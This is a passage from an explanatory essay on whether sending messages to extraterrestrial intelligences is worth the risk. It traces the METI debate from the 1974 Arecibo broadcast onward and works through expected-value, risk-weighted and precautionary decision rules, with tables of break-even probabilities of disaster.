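# First contact with radically different intelligences: when the expected cost of a bad encounter justifies extreme caution

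## What is a first encounter with a radically different intelligence, and who has urged caution?

A first encounter with a radically different intelligence is humanity's first contact, by signal, by machine or in person, with a nonhuman mind whose abilities and aims people cannot infer from their own. Nobody has detected extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI), meaning intelligent beings or machines that originated beyond Earth. Astronomers have nevertheless argued since the 1970s about how careful to be, because existing transmitters might bring about an encounter.

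The argument for caution has three premises: the other party may be far more capable than humans, its aims are unknown, and the effects of meeting it may be impossible to undo. The argument is much weaker if any one of these is false. A party with little power could do little harm, people could plan to some extent for one whose aims they knew, and they could correct a reversible mistake.

Sullivan (1979), in *What If We Succeed?*, argued that any civilization we reach by radio is almost certainly more advanced than ours, because a less advanced one could not communicate across space and one at exactly our stage would be a remarkable coincidence. The argument is a good one, but how far ahead they would be is a guess. The journalist Steven Johnson gave an estimate in the New York Times Magazine, which *Wrestling with METI* (2017), on the interstellar exploration website Centauri Dreams, discusses.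 In a universe almost 14 billion years old, a civilization whose history ran a tenth of one percent ahead of ours would have had radio for some 14 million years. This assumes that civilizations develop on roughly the same timeline and keep advancing, but Centauri Dreams raises the possibility that progress might level off.

An intelligence whose aims are unknown may not be hostile, but nobody has evidence either way. A radio signal travels at the speed of light, so no one can call it back once it is sent. A reply from a planet *x* light years away takes at least 2*x* years, so the people who live with the result may be the senders' distant descendants. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, count this among the fundamental objections to messaging, since senders cannot take responsibility for something that may matter only in hundreds or thousands of years.

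Humans could encounter such an intelligence by finding one or by making one. An intelligence around another star would already have its abilities and aims, so humans could choose only whether to seek its attention. The makers of an artificial intelligence (AI) have more choices: they can test an early version, alter it, or decide not to build it. But they also create a risk that would not otherwise exist, and their AI would be on Earth rather than light years away. Johnson named both building superintelligent computers and sending messages to the stars as decisions that might carry a risk of human extinction and that call for some new form of global oversight. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable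 and the public strongly supports it. Opponents of messaging similarly demand wide agreement before any irreversible step.

### Listening, messaging and the silence

In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), researchers look and listen for signals and other signs of technology but send nothing. The search began in earnest around 1960 with radio telescopes and now also covers laser pulses, industrial pollution in the air of distant planets and very large structures around stars. Taylor (2026), in *'We're not prepared!'*, reviews the results, which include no confirmed detections. The best-known candidate, the "Wow!" signal of 1977, lasted 72 seconds and never recurred, and its cause remains unsettled. In 2025 the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb suggested that 3I/ATLAS, an object from outside the solar system, might be a piece of technology, but it was a comet.

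Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), or active SETI, means deliberately sending signals into space in the hope that someone will find them. It differs from leakage, the radio and radar emissions that escape into space as a by-product of ordinary use. *Speaking Out to Outer Space* examines the 14 deliberate messages sent between 1962 and 2018 and finds that the senders shifted from political and scientific elites to companies and private individuals.

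The Fermi paradox, which underlies both activities, is that no one has observed any extraterrestrials, although many might be expected. Vidal and colleagues explain this expectation by noting that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about a million years. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, long enough for 4,500 such crossings, and most stars in the part of the galaxy thought suitable for life are older than the Sun. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded from such figures that humanity is alone. Vidal and colleagues call that inference flawed, because astronomers have barely begun to search for probes or traces of past visits.

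David Brin, an astrophysicist, novelist and leading opponent of messaging extraterrestrials, writes in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that more than a hundred explanations have been proposed for the silence of other civilizations. One of them, the dark forest hypothesis, holds that civilizations stay silent because any stranger might be deadly. The silence has been used to argue both against messaging and for it. Brin reports a common complaint about messaging, that if everybody else is quiet, perhaps they know something. Zaitsev (2011), in *Rationale for METI*, suggests that every civilization's own experts may have scared it out of transmitting, so that all of them listen and none transmits. The silence is consistent with both explanations, and also with there being no other civilizations to hear.

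Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a driver can buy a parking ticket for $3 or risk an $80 fine, and an inspector comes by one time in twenty. Not paying has an expected cost of 0.05 × $80 + 0.95 × $0 = $4, so buying the ticket is the better policy, even though a driver who doesn't buy one avoids a fine nineteen times out of twenty. The case for extreme caution about a first encounter has the same form, with a catastrophe in place of the fine, but a driver can learn how often inspectors come, while the probability of a catastrophe is unknown. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, traces the whole dispute over messaging to a more basic problem, which is that nobody can say whether the expected value of a response from an extraterrestrial intelligence is positive or negative.

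### From Arecibo to *Nature Physics*

People worried about contact before anyone had sent a message to the stars. After the United States founded NASA in 1958, the Brookings Institution studied what the space programme might bring. As Sullivan recounts, the institution warned that anthropologists know of many societies, sure of their place in the world, that fell apart after meeting unfamiliar societies with different ideas.

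The dispute proper dates from November 1974. In *Greetings, E.T. (Please Don't Murder Us)*, Johnson (2017) describes the ceremony on 16 November at which a few hundred guests celebrated an upgrade to the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico, then the world's largest radio telescope. To mark the occasion, astronomers beamed 1,679 binary digits towards Messier 13, a cluster of about 300,000 stars. The digits form a crude picture of a human being and our planet.

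Martin Ryle, a Nobel laureate in radio astronomy and Britain's Astronomer Royal, objected. He urged that nobody attempt direct contact without international agreement, possibly through the International Astronomical Union, since "they" might not be friendly and might see the Earth as a place to colonize and exploit. That danger was a weak objection to this particular message. Sullivan notes that the signal would take 24,000 years to arrive and would by then probably be too faint to detect. Brin, who is critical of messaging, calls the broadcast a harmless stunt that its designers meant for an audience on Earth. Ryle's other point, about who has the right to decide, applies to any message and remains relevant.

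His fear of colonization also met resistance. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell thought it absurd that anyone would cross such distances for slaves, cattle or minerals, because a civilization able to make the trip could manufacture whatever it lacked. But the biologist George Wald, another Nobel laureate, had already described a harm that could occur without ill will. He dreaded that humanity would live off the achievements of a more advanced civilization, as if by an umbilical cord, and lose respect for its own achievements.

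A quarter of a century later, the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev began sending messages to nearby stars. Gindilis and Gurvits list his campaigns in *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019): Cosmic Call in 1999, the Teenage Message in 2001 (with music for the theremin), a second Cosmic Call in 2003 and A Message from Earth in 2008. He sent them all from the 70-metre dish at Evpatoria in Crimea, in 16 sessions totalling about 41 hours. The target stars of the first Cosmic Call are 32 to 70 light years away, so a reply from the nearest could in principle arrive within a human lifetime.

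Critics worried as much about how that first message came about as about its content. According to Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016), a Texas company wanted to send a message to the stars, two Canadian scientists devised a symbolic language for it, and Zaitsev had access to a transmitter. The two Cosmic Calls together cost about $100,000, much of it from small donations. Ukraine's space agency, alarmed by press attention and warnings of danger, stopped the 1999 transmission after the first star. Zaitsev hurried to Kiev to reassure the officials, and the transmission resumed.

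Zaitsev defended his broadcasts by arguing that hiding is futile, because a civilization able to travel here would long since have noticed the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere. Astronomers also need powerful radar to track dangerous asteroids, and he estimated that extraterrestrials were about a million times more likely to detect those pulses than his messages. He also thought that a society which forbids itself to send messages would become apathetic and die out, though he gave little support for this. Russian SETI scientists meeting in 2005 shared his support for signalling and agreed that it should continue alongside the search. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, calculated that Zaitsev's messages were faint and very unlikely to be detected, even from very nearby stars. If they are right, the broadcasts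 did little harm but also achieved little of what Zaitsev hoped for.

By then the dispute had split the SETI community. Brin, the former diplomat Michael Michaud and John Billingham, who had run NASA's SETI programme, resigned from SETI committees in protest at what they saw as a drift towards sending messages without consultation.

The physicist Stephen Hawking brought the issue to a much larger public in 2010. Hot Air's *Why these scientists fear contact with space aliens* (2017) reprints his warning that we need only look at ourselves to see how intelligent life might become something "we wouldn't want to meet", and his comparison to Columbus's arrival among Native Americans, which "didn't turn out so well". Because Hawking was famous, the warning got more weight than its details deserved. Brin found it far-fetched that aliens would come to plunder Earth's resources, and complained that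 eminent people tend to comment before reading what others have worked out. Hawking did not oppose searching, and in 2015 he helped the investor Yuri Milner launch Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million listening programme.

In February of that year, a group of scientists and others issued a public statement against unilateral messaging, timed for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* reports the statement and the argument that followed. The signatories, who included Brin and Elon Musk but not Hawking, held that nobody can know how an ETI would react and that a worldwide discussion must come before any message. Seth Shostak, a SETI researcher, replied that it was too late to worry, because any society advanced enough to threaten Earth would have receivers good enough to pick up the signals Earth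 already leaks. Brin answered that this leakage is far too weak to detect at interstellar distances.

The following year, the physicist Mark Buchanan argued in *Nature Physics* that any civilization able to detect us would probably be very advanced and might not treat us well, and that messaging seemed, at the very least, "morally questionable", as quoted by Hot Air. Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, a San Francisco group that promotes messaging, replied there with a letter titled "In defence of METI". He wrote that scientists already judge such projects by peer review, and that a proposal to transmit should compete for time at a public observatory like any other experiment. Peer review can establish whether an experiment is well designed and worth the telescope time, but Buchanan was concerned about risks to people who have no part in the experiment, and a panel of astronomers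 has no special standing to accept those risks on their behalf.

Vakoch told Inside Outer Space that sending powerful, intentional signals was one of his group's top priorities. In 2017 the group sent a message to GJ 273b, a planet close enough that an answer could arrive around the middle of this century, according to Universe Today. Dan Werthimer, a SETI researcher at Berkeley, compared sending such messages to shouting in a forest before knowing whether there are tigers in it. NASA Watch also quotes his estimate that 98 percent of astronomers and SETI researchers think messaging is potentially dangerous, though he cites no survey.

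### What each side wants

Advocates of messaging want to send signals to nearby stars now, alongside the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, with no permission beyond the usual scientific review. They hope to gain knowledge and perhaps help, and they argue that a civilization able to hurt us could find us anyway. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) similarly looks to friendly aliens to help reduce dangers humans have created, and criticizes the scepticism about contact that it says now dominates science and politics.

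Opponents of messaging extraterrestrials support listening for signals, but want nobody to transmit until an international discussion extending well beyond astronomy has weighed the risk. Nine of them, in Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017), point to the Asilomar conferences of the 1970s, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering and then continued their research. No policy currently limits what anyone may send.

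Shostak doubts that such a discussion could ever end in permission to transmit. He argues that if the worst outcome is lethal, no level of risk will count as acceptable and the pause will last forever. Brin denies wanting a permanent ban, and thinks one would be unworkable because private individuals will soon own transmitters strong enough to reach the stars. He allows that a careful review might clear some messages, but he does not say how small the danger would have to be. Until somebody sets that threshold, Shostak's suspicion is reasonable.

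Haqq-Misra describes a neutral position between the camps. People who hold it make no assumption about how an extraterrestrial intelligence would behave and consider both searching and messaging unlikely to succeed, so they would let both continue as long as someone is willing to pay. As soon as either succeeded, all messaging would stop while the world discussed what to do next.

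## How is the expected cost of a bad encounter worked out?

The camps disagree about one quantity, the expected value of a response. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2013) breaks it down into the chance that someone detects a signal from Earth and the good or harm a response might do, then adds the ordinary costs and benefits of transmitting. Lone Signal, a company with its own messaging project, funded the work and asked the team to include its transmitter. The team says it worked independently, and the validity of the equations doesn't depend on who funded them.

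### The chance of detection

The chance that an extraterrestrial intelligence detects a signal from Earth is

p_d = (V / V_g) × N × f_d

Here V is the volume of space within which a good receiver could pick up the signal. It grows with the transmitter's power and with how long it is switched on. V_g is the volume of the galaxy, so V/V_g is the share of the galaxy that the signal covers. N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy, and f_d is the fraction of them that keep radio telescopes that can detect a signal of that strength. Even if they couldn't understand the message, the signal would show them that somebody on Earth has technology.

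Suppose that a signal covers a millionth of the galaxy, that the galaxy holds 10,000 civilizations, and that one in ten of them has suitable telescopes. Then p_d = 0.000001 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 0.001. Strictly, this product is the expected number of civilizations that detect the signal, so it approximates the probability of detection only while it is well below one. N also includes humanity, so the formula gives a small positive chance even when N is 1 and no one else exists to detect the signal, though the paper sets the chance to zero in that case.

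Humans can change V but not N or f_d, and nobody knows the value of N or f_d. The estimate of N uses the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake and others developed for a 1961 meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each system, and the fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology arises. The last factor is L, the average lifetime of a technological civilization. Astronomers have reasonable figures for the first two factors and little more than guesses for most of the others.

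L also determines whether two civilizations can overlap for long enough to affect each other, so Haqq-Misra and colleagues multiply the expected response by a longevity term, Λ. This term equals 1 if an average civilization lasts at least as long as light takes to reach its nearest neighbour (Lc ≥ r_nearest, where c is the speed of light and r_nearest is the distance to that neighbour), and 0 otherwise. The table applies this condition to the three estimates they list, all of which assume that L is 10,000 years.

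| Estimate | Civilizations in the galaxy (N) | Distance to the nearest, in light years | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bank meeting, 1961 | 10 | about 15,000 | 0 |
| "Rare Earth" view, on which complex life hardly ever evolves | 1 | about 2,200,000 | 0 |
| Drake's later estimate | 10,000 | about 2,500 | 1 |

Under two of the three estimates, contact therefore drops out of the calculation, and a message could serve at most as a time capsule. The condition is, if anything, too lenient because a reply also has to travel back, but doubling the distance to account for this doesn't change any of the results in the table.

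The average lifetime, L, may also be the wrong thing to measure. Vidal and colleagues ask what L could mean for a civilization that has spread to many stars, where some colonies die out and others change until they lose any link with their parent. Haqq-Misra and colleagues allow that one civilization that had settled much of the galaxy might be more likely to detect us than several small ones. N would then be low, but the danger or benefit could be close by.

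### What a response might do

Once someone has detected Earth and responded, the framework allows three outcomes: beneficial, harmful and neutral, with probabilities p_B, p_H and p_N that add up to 1. M_B is the size of the benefit, a positive number, and M_H is the size of the harm, a negative one. A neutral outcome counts as zero. The expected response is therefore

⟨M⟩ = p_B × M_B + p_H × M_H

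M_B and M_H are averages over many possible encounters. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) had already surveyed these encounters.

The smallest benefit on the list is detection alone, which would answer an old question but might change politics no more than Copernicus did. A friendly civilization could also discuss mathematics and physics with us, help with hunger or disease, or, in the best case, explain how to survive dangerous technologies. An encounter would be neutral if the civilization hid from us or never noticed us. It could also be neutral if we did notice them, for example if we picked up a planet's stray broadcasts and found them uninteresting, or had to look after a stranded crew, as in the film *District 9*.

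An extraterrestrial civilization could harm humans intentionally without being selfish. Baum and colleagues, like Bracewell, doubt that anyone would cross space to eat or enslave humans. They take more seriously the possibility that a civilization that values life or happiness wherever it occurs might destroy humanity. It might conclude that Earth's resources would support more of what it values if humans were gone, or that a fast-growing humanity will one day threaten others and is easiest to stop early.

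An alien civilization could also harm us without meaning to. Visitors might carry a disease to which no human has immunity, although alien germs might be unable to infect anything on Earth. A disease that spared people could still kill crops or livestock, and an invasive species could disrupt ecosystems. Visitors might crush us by accident during an unrelated manoeuvre, much as humans have wiped out species they had not noticed. Radio contact alone could pass on something like a computer virus, or biological information that humans then turned into a weapon. Even a generous civilization might demoralize humanity, as Wald feared. So p_H is larger than the chance of meeting someone hostile.

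Baum and colleagues also list runaway artificial intelligence, self-replicating probes and physics experiments that go wrong, any of which a well-meaning civilization might release into the galaxy by mistake. These dangers fit the later framework poorly because it multiplies p_H by the chance that someone detects Earth. A swarm of probes spreading everywhere would arrive whether or not anyone had detected us, so keeping quiet would not protect us from it, though it is still a reason to worry about extraterrestrials.

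Harmful scenarios outnumber beneficial ones in the survey, but Baum and colleagues warn that this does not make harm likely. There may be more of them only because harm is easier to imagine in detail.

### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the chance of disaster at which expected losses equal expected gains. To find it, count human extinction as a loss of 1 and let *b* be the value of good contact on the same scale. Set neutral outcomes aside for the moment, so that if the chance of disaster is *p*, the chance of good contact is 1 − *p*. The expected response is then

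⟨M⟩ = (1 − *p*) × *b* − *p*

which is zero when *p* = *b* / (1 + *b*). If good contact is worth a tenth of what extinction would cost, the limit is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent, and above that contact is a bad bet. If good contact is worth a thousandth, the limit is about 0.1 percent. Two people who agree entirely about how dangerous extraterrestrials are can therefore still disagree about contact, because one of them expects more from a friendly reply.

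Neutral outcomes lower the limit on the chance of disaster because they leave less chance of a benefit. The ratio of disasters to good encounters must still stay below *b*, so if nine responses in ten would be neutral and *b* is a tenth, the overall chance of disaster must stay below about 0.9 percent. Milder harms raise the limit on the chance of harm in general, because M_H is an average and is smaller if most harmful encounters would be survivable.

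Economists have estimated something like *b* for artificial intelligence, where the benefits are easier to value. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, describes a model by Charles Jones in which people with one common type of preference would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 50-fold rise in consumption. In the formula above, a limit of one in three implies that the rise is half as good as extinction is bad. Nobody can value a message from another civilization in this way, because nobody knows what it would contain.

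### When the chance of detection matters

For messaging as a whole, Haqq-Misra and colleagues arrive at

U_M = p_d × ⟨M⟩ × Λ + M_M − M_C

U_M is the value of messaging. M_M is the good that messaging does even if nobody replies, such as engaging the public, teaching students or leaving a record of human culture that might outlast us. M_C is the cost of messaging. By one estimate, a dedicated transmitter would have to run for at least a century to reach stars within 50 light years and get a reply, at a cost of several million dollars.

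Because p_d is never negative, it cannot make a negative ⟨M⟩ positive. If ⟨M⟩ is negative, a higher chance of detection makes messaging worse. But p_d does determine whether the expected loss outweighs the ordinary benefits. If *b* is again a tenth, and a fifth of responses would be disastrous and the rest good, then ⟨M⟩ = 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.12. Suppose Λ is 1 and a project's ordinary benefits exceed its costs by a millionth of the loss from extinction. The project is then worthwhile only if p_d is below 0.000001 / 0.12, about one in 120,000. At the one-in-a-thousand chance worked out earlier, the expected loss is 120 times the net benefit.

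p_d should include only what a message adds to the existing chance that someone has noticed Earth. Haqq-Misra and colleagues would therefore allow messages fainter than Earth's existing leakage to continue for their educational value. For stronger messages, they expect the first term to dominate, so the decision depends on whether ⟨M⟩ is positive or negative.

They apply the same reasoning to ordinary radio and assume that its benefits, M_R, far exceed any expected loss from contact. They compare ignoring that loss to ignoring the chance that a lion will eat you before a tossed coin lands. The comparison is weak because we have good reason to think such lion attacks are rare, whereas they admit they cannot estimate p_d × ⟨M⟩ at all. They argue more practically that humanity will not give up radio over such an uncertain risk, and that military communications and asteroid-tracking radar reduce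 other risks.

### Why the authors leave the numbers blank

Haqq-Misra and colleagues give no values for p_B, p_H, M_B or M_H. Nobody has observed an extraterrestrial intelligence, so they think nothing constrains these terms and any figure would only reflect the author's expectations. Baum and colleagues also give no values, but they regard this as a gap to fill. They call for a formal risk analysis and think that models of how fast civilizations can expand and surveys of other planets could narrow the range of values for some of the terms.

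Haqq-Misra, writing alone in 2018, went further and tried to prove that only a detection could settle whether contact would be good or bad. He relied on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Haqq-Misra restated the question about contact as whether a certain program stops, and concluded that it has no answer. His proof fails because one can restate easy questions the same way, such as whether 7 is prime. He would need to show instead that a method for judging contact would also solve Turing's problem. His informal claim is more plausible, since no telescope can observe the intentions of an undiscovered civilization, but evidence can shift the odds without settling the question.

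In his terms, opponents of messaging take ⟨M⟩ to be negative, advocates take it to be positive, and the neutral policy sets it to zero, so the value of messaging is minus its cost. Setting ⟨M⟩ to zero is a stronger assumption than it looks, because someone who doesn't know whether a bet is good or bad has no reason to believe its gains and losses cancel exactly.

Even without numbers, the framework shows what people must believe to justify their decision. Someone who sends a powerful signal may think good contact would be a thousandth as good as extinction would be bad. They must then believe that disasters are less than a thousandth as likely as good encounters, unless the ordinary benefits make up the difference. An opponent with the same values must believe that disasters are more than a thousandth as likely, or reject expected value as the way to decide.

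### Counting future generations

The size of M_H depends heavily on whose lives count. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, compares messaging to Russian roulette with civilization at stake, including everyone who might ever live. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known estimate of how many people that might be. If a billion people were alive on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives, over a million times the number of people alive now.

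Thorstad objects that such calculations overlook the other ways humanity might die out. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an extinction risk of less than two in a million per century. Yet many who stress the value of the far future put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. If the risk per century is a constant *r*, the expected number of further centuries is roughly (1 − *r*) / *r*, which is 4 if *r* is 20 percent and 99 if it is 1 percent.

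The next table applies these figures to the break-even example. It assumes ten billion people per century, as one of Thorstad's models does, and keeps the value of good contact at 0.8 billion lives, a tenth of the present population.

| Who counts | Lives lost in extinction | Break-even chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 9% |
| Future people too, with a 20% extinction risk per century | about 48 billion | 1.6% |
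| Future people too, with a 1% extinction risk per century | about 1 trillion | 0.08% |
| Bostrom's billion years | 10^16 | 0.000008% |

The lower rows of the table apply if the risk of extinction is expected to fall soon and stay low. The limit is lower in those rows only because the table holds the benefit fixed while the loss grows. If contact made every later life a tenth better, the benefit would grow too, and the limit would stay at 9 percent in every row. Help with survival, the benefit stressed in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, would be worth even more. Advice that removed a 20 percent chance of extinction would be worth a fifth of M_H, which puts the limit at about 17 percent. Counting future generations therefore favours caution only if the harm from bad contact would outlast the benefits of good contact. It often would, because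 extinction is permanent, but this also assumes that the benefits would end sooner.

The other extinction risks also allow a more gradual longevity term. A reply from 2,500 light years away takes at least 5,000 years. At an extinction risk of 1 percent per century, humanity has about a 60 percent chance of surviving to receive it, and at 20 percent the chance is about one in 70,000. A lower chance of survival shrinks the expected gains and losses from contact by the same proportion, so it can make contact unimportant but not safe.

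Some philosophers reject the larger totals. Thorstad mentions the views that there is no moral reason to create happy people and that the wellbeing of future people should count for less. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist and finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting to get superintelligent AI. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He leaves out the perspective that puts reducing existential risk first, which might give a very different answer.

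When a message goes to any but the nearest stars, nearly everyone who could gain or lose from a reply has yet to be born. Counting only people alive today therefore leaves almost no expected cost or benefit to weigh. The case for caution and any hope of benefit both depend on giving future people some weight.

But giving them weight does not always favour caution. Baum imagines an AI with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population is the same with or without the AI. He then asks what people should do if success would multiply the population by ten. By expected value alone, they should accept any chance of extinction below 90 percent.

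## When should a small or unknown chance of disaster decide the matter?

Most people would refuse Baum's gamble long before the chance of extinction reached 90 percent. They may understand the arithmetic but think that expected value is the wrong rule for a one-time choice, or that it is useless when nobody knows the probabilities. Philosophers have proposed other rules to address each objection. People who agree on every fact about extraterrestrials can still make different decisions because they follow different rules.

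### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that lets people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Utility measures how much someone values an outcome. She imagines a student choosing between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99 percent chance, success as a musician is worth 10 and has a 10 percent chance, and failure at either is worth 0. Music has a slightly higher expected utility, 1 compared with 0.99. A cautious student might square the chances of success before multiplying, which puts law ahead, 0.98 to 0.1. The cautious student has the same values and beliefs but cares more about avoiding failure. Buchak thinks both attitudes are reasonable.

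To apply the rule, start with the value of the worst outcome. Then add each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight *r* that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For contact that ends in either extinction (−1) or a benefit *b*, with *p* the chance of extinction, this gives

REU = −1 + *r*(1 − *p*) × (1 + *b*)

If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*x*) = *x*² and *b* is a tenth, as in the earlier example, the result is zero when (1 − *p*)² = 1/1.1, so the break-even probability is about 4.7 percent instead of 9 percent. A more cautious person might use *r*(*x*) = *x*^2.5, which gives the worse half of the possibilities nearly five times the weight of the better half but lowers the break-even probability only to 3.7 percent. Buchak suggests that this is close to the limit of reasonable caution, though she calls her numbers very speculative.

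Risk aversion matters much more when the benefit is unlikely. The table shows the highest acceptable chance that a response will be disastrous, ignoring the ordinary costs and benefits of messaging.

| Situation | Expected value | *r*(*x*) = *x*² | *r*(*x*) = *x*^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone responds, and the outcome is good or disastrous | 9% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Someone responds, and nine outcomes in ten are neutral | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
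| A message has one chance in a thousand of getting a response, which is good or disastrous | 9% | 0.005% | 0.0001% |

In the last row, squaring reduces the weight on good contact from one in a thousand to one in a million and roughly doubles the weight on disaster. A risk-averse person therefore has almost no reason to send a single faint message in the hope of a reply, though it might still be worth sending as a way to interest schoolchildren in astronomy.

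At a 4 percent chance of disaster, someone who squares the chances, as in the last row, would refuse to send a single message but approve a campaign so large that a response was certain, although the campaign is far more dangerous. Buchak holds that people should judge whole courses of action, not each choice in isolation, partly because repeating a gamble evens out the luck. That reasoning works for coin flips but badly for contact, because one disaster ends the series and no later success can make up for it.

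If many attitudes to risk are reasonable, somebody has to decide whose should count. Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs everyone's permission to drive anyway, but can repair them and make everyone late without asking. Buchak applies this to climate policy with a simplified example. Unrestricted emissions carry a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise give them 500. Limits on emissions cut the chance to 1 percent, but also remove the 500. By expected utility, unrestricted emissions are better, at −25 against −100. With the risk-averse weighting *r*(*x*) = *x*^2.5, the limits are better, at about −248 against −764.

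The argument applies well to messaging, since the consequences would fall mainly on future people. Its weak point is the claim that people may blame us for a risk that went badly but not for a benefit we passed up. Buchak says she doesn't know why this is so, only that our considered practices work this way. Advocates of messaging could also argue that if humanity is heading for a disaster that others could help it avoid, staying silent is like driving with the broken seatbelts.

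### Planning for the worst case

Buchak's rule still requires probabilities. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting without them. These rules restrict actions that might cause grave harm, even when the harm is unproven. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The stronger Wingspread statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and calls for an open, democratic process that includes the people who might be affected. Opponents of messaging who want a worldwide discussion before anyone transmits are asking for something very like the Wingspread version.

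A stricter version uses the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If sending a message could end in extinction and silence could not, maximin forbids sending, however unlikely the extinction and however large the possible benefit. This is far too cautious as a general rule. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better by 1, even if the 15 is almost certain.

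The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls. The people choosing must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and the options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes. He thinks climate change qualifies because some of the possible outcomes are catastrophic, nobody knows the probability of abrupt change, and the estimated cost of stabilizing emissions was only about 2 percent of world production. In a 2006 paper, he added that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

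Messaging clearly meets Gardiner's condition about probabilities, and extinction is unacceptable. But people disagree about the gains. Someone who expects little more than an interesting exchange about mathematics could give it up more easily than someone who hopes for help in surviving the next century. People also disagree about whether an attack across interstellar space is realistic. So Gardiner's conditions help identify the disagreements about messaging but don't settle them.

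The maximin case for silence also depends on the assumption that silence is safe, which Adam Korbitz disputes in a chapter of Vakoch's collection *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014). He draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent because both acting and not acting carry risks. A regulator who delays a new medicine to avoid side effects also prolongs the illness it would have treated. Korbitz argues that a message might similarly attract a destroyer, but it might also bring help against an asteroid, a supernova or humanity's own technology, and nobody can say whether sending a message or staying silent has the worse worst case.

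His objection is easy to test with a small table. Extinction again counts as −1 and good contact as 0.1.

| | Hostile listener | Friendly listener | Friendly listener, and humanity dies out without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With only the first two scenarios, the worst result of sending is −1 and the worst result of silence is 0, so maximin favours silence. Adding the third makes both worst results −1, so maximin no longer favours either option. Under a related rule, minimax regret, adding the third scenario changes the better choice from silence to sending. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and the best that any choice would have yielded in the same scenario, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With two scenarios, the largest regret is 1 for sending and 0.1 for silence. With three,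 it is still 1 for sending but rises to 1.1 for silence.

Because neither rule considers how likely a scenario is, the decision depends on which scenarios someone has thought to list. This is a serious defect in both rules, but it doesn't make the two dangers equal. For silence to be fatal, a listener must be friendly and able to help, and the help must arrive before the disaster. Help from a distant star would come thousands of years too late for most of the dangers on Korbitz's list, while an attack could do harm whenever it came. Rescue is more plausible from the nearest stars, but there are few of them.

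Korbitz also writes that rescue is no less probable than attack "given our current state of knowledge". He is right that nobody can calculate either probability, but that does not make the two equal.

His psychological points are better. People judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, and films have shown them many alien invasions. They fixate on the worst case without asking how likely it is, and they mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. They also accept risks they choose more readily than risks others impose on them, though that is hardly a bias. These tendencies may explain why fear of messaging spreads so easily, but they do not show that the fear is mistaken.

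Nick Nielsen (2013), in *SETI, METI, and Existential Risk*, takes the objection to silence further. He argues that there is no risk-free condition to return to, and that a civilization that rejects messaging as too dangerous may stagnate permanently, as might whole galaxies if others reason the same way. The first claim is true, and a good reason to compare risks instead of trying to eliminate them. The second needs support that Nielsen doesn't give. A civilization could decline to announce itself and still explore, build and search the sky, as ours did for most of its history.

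### Tiny chances of enormous losses

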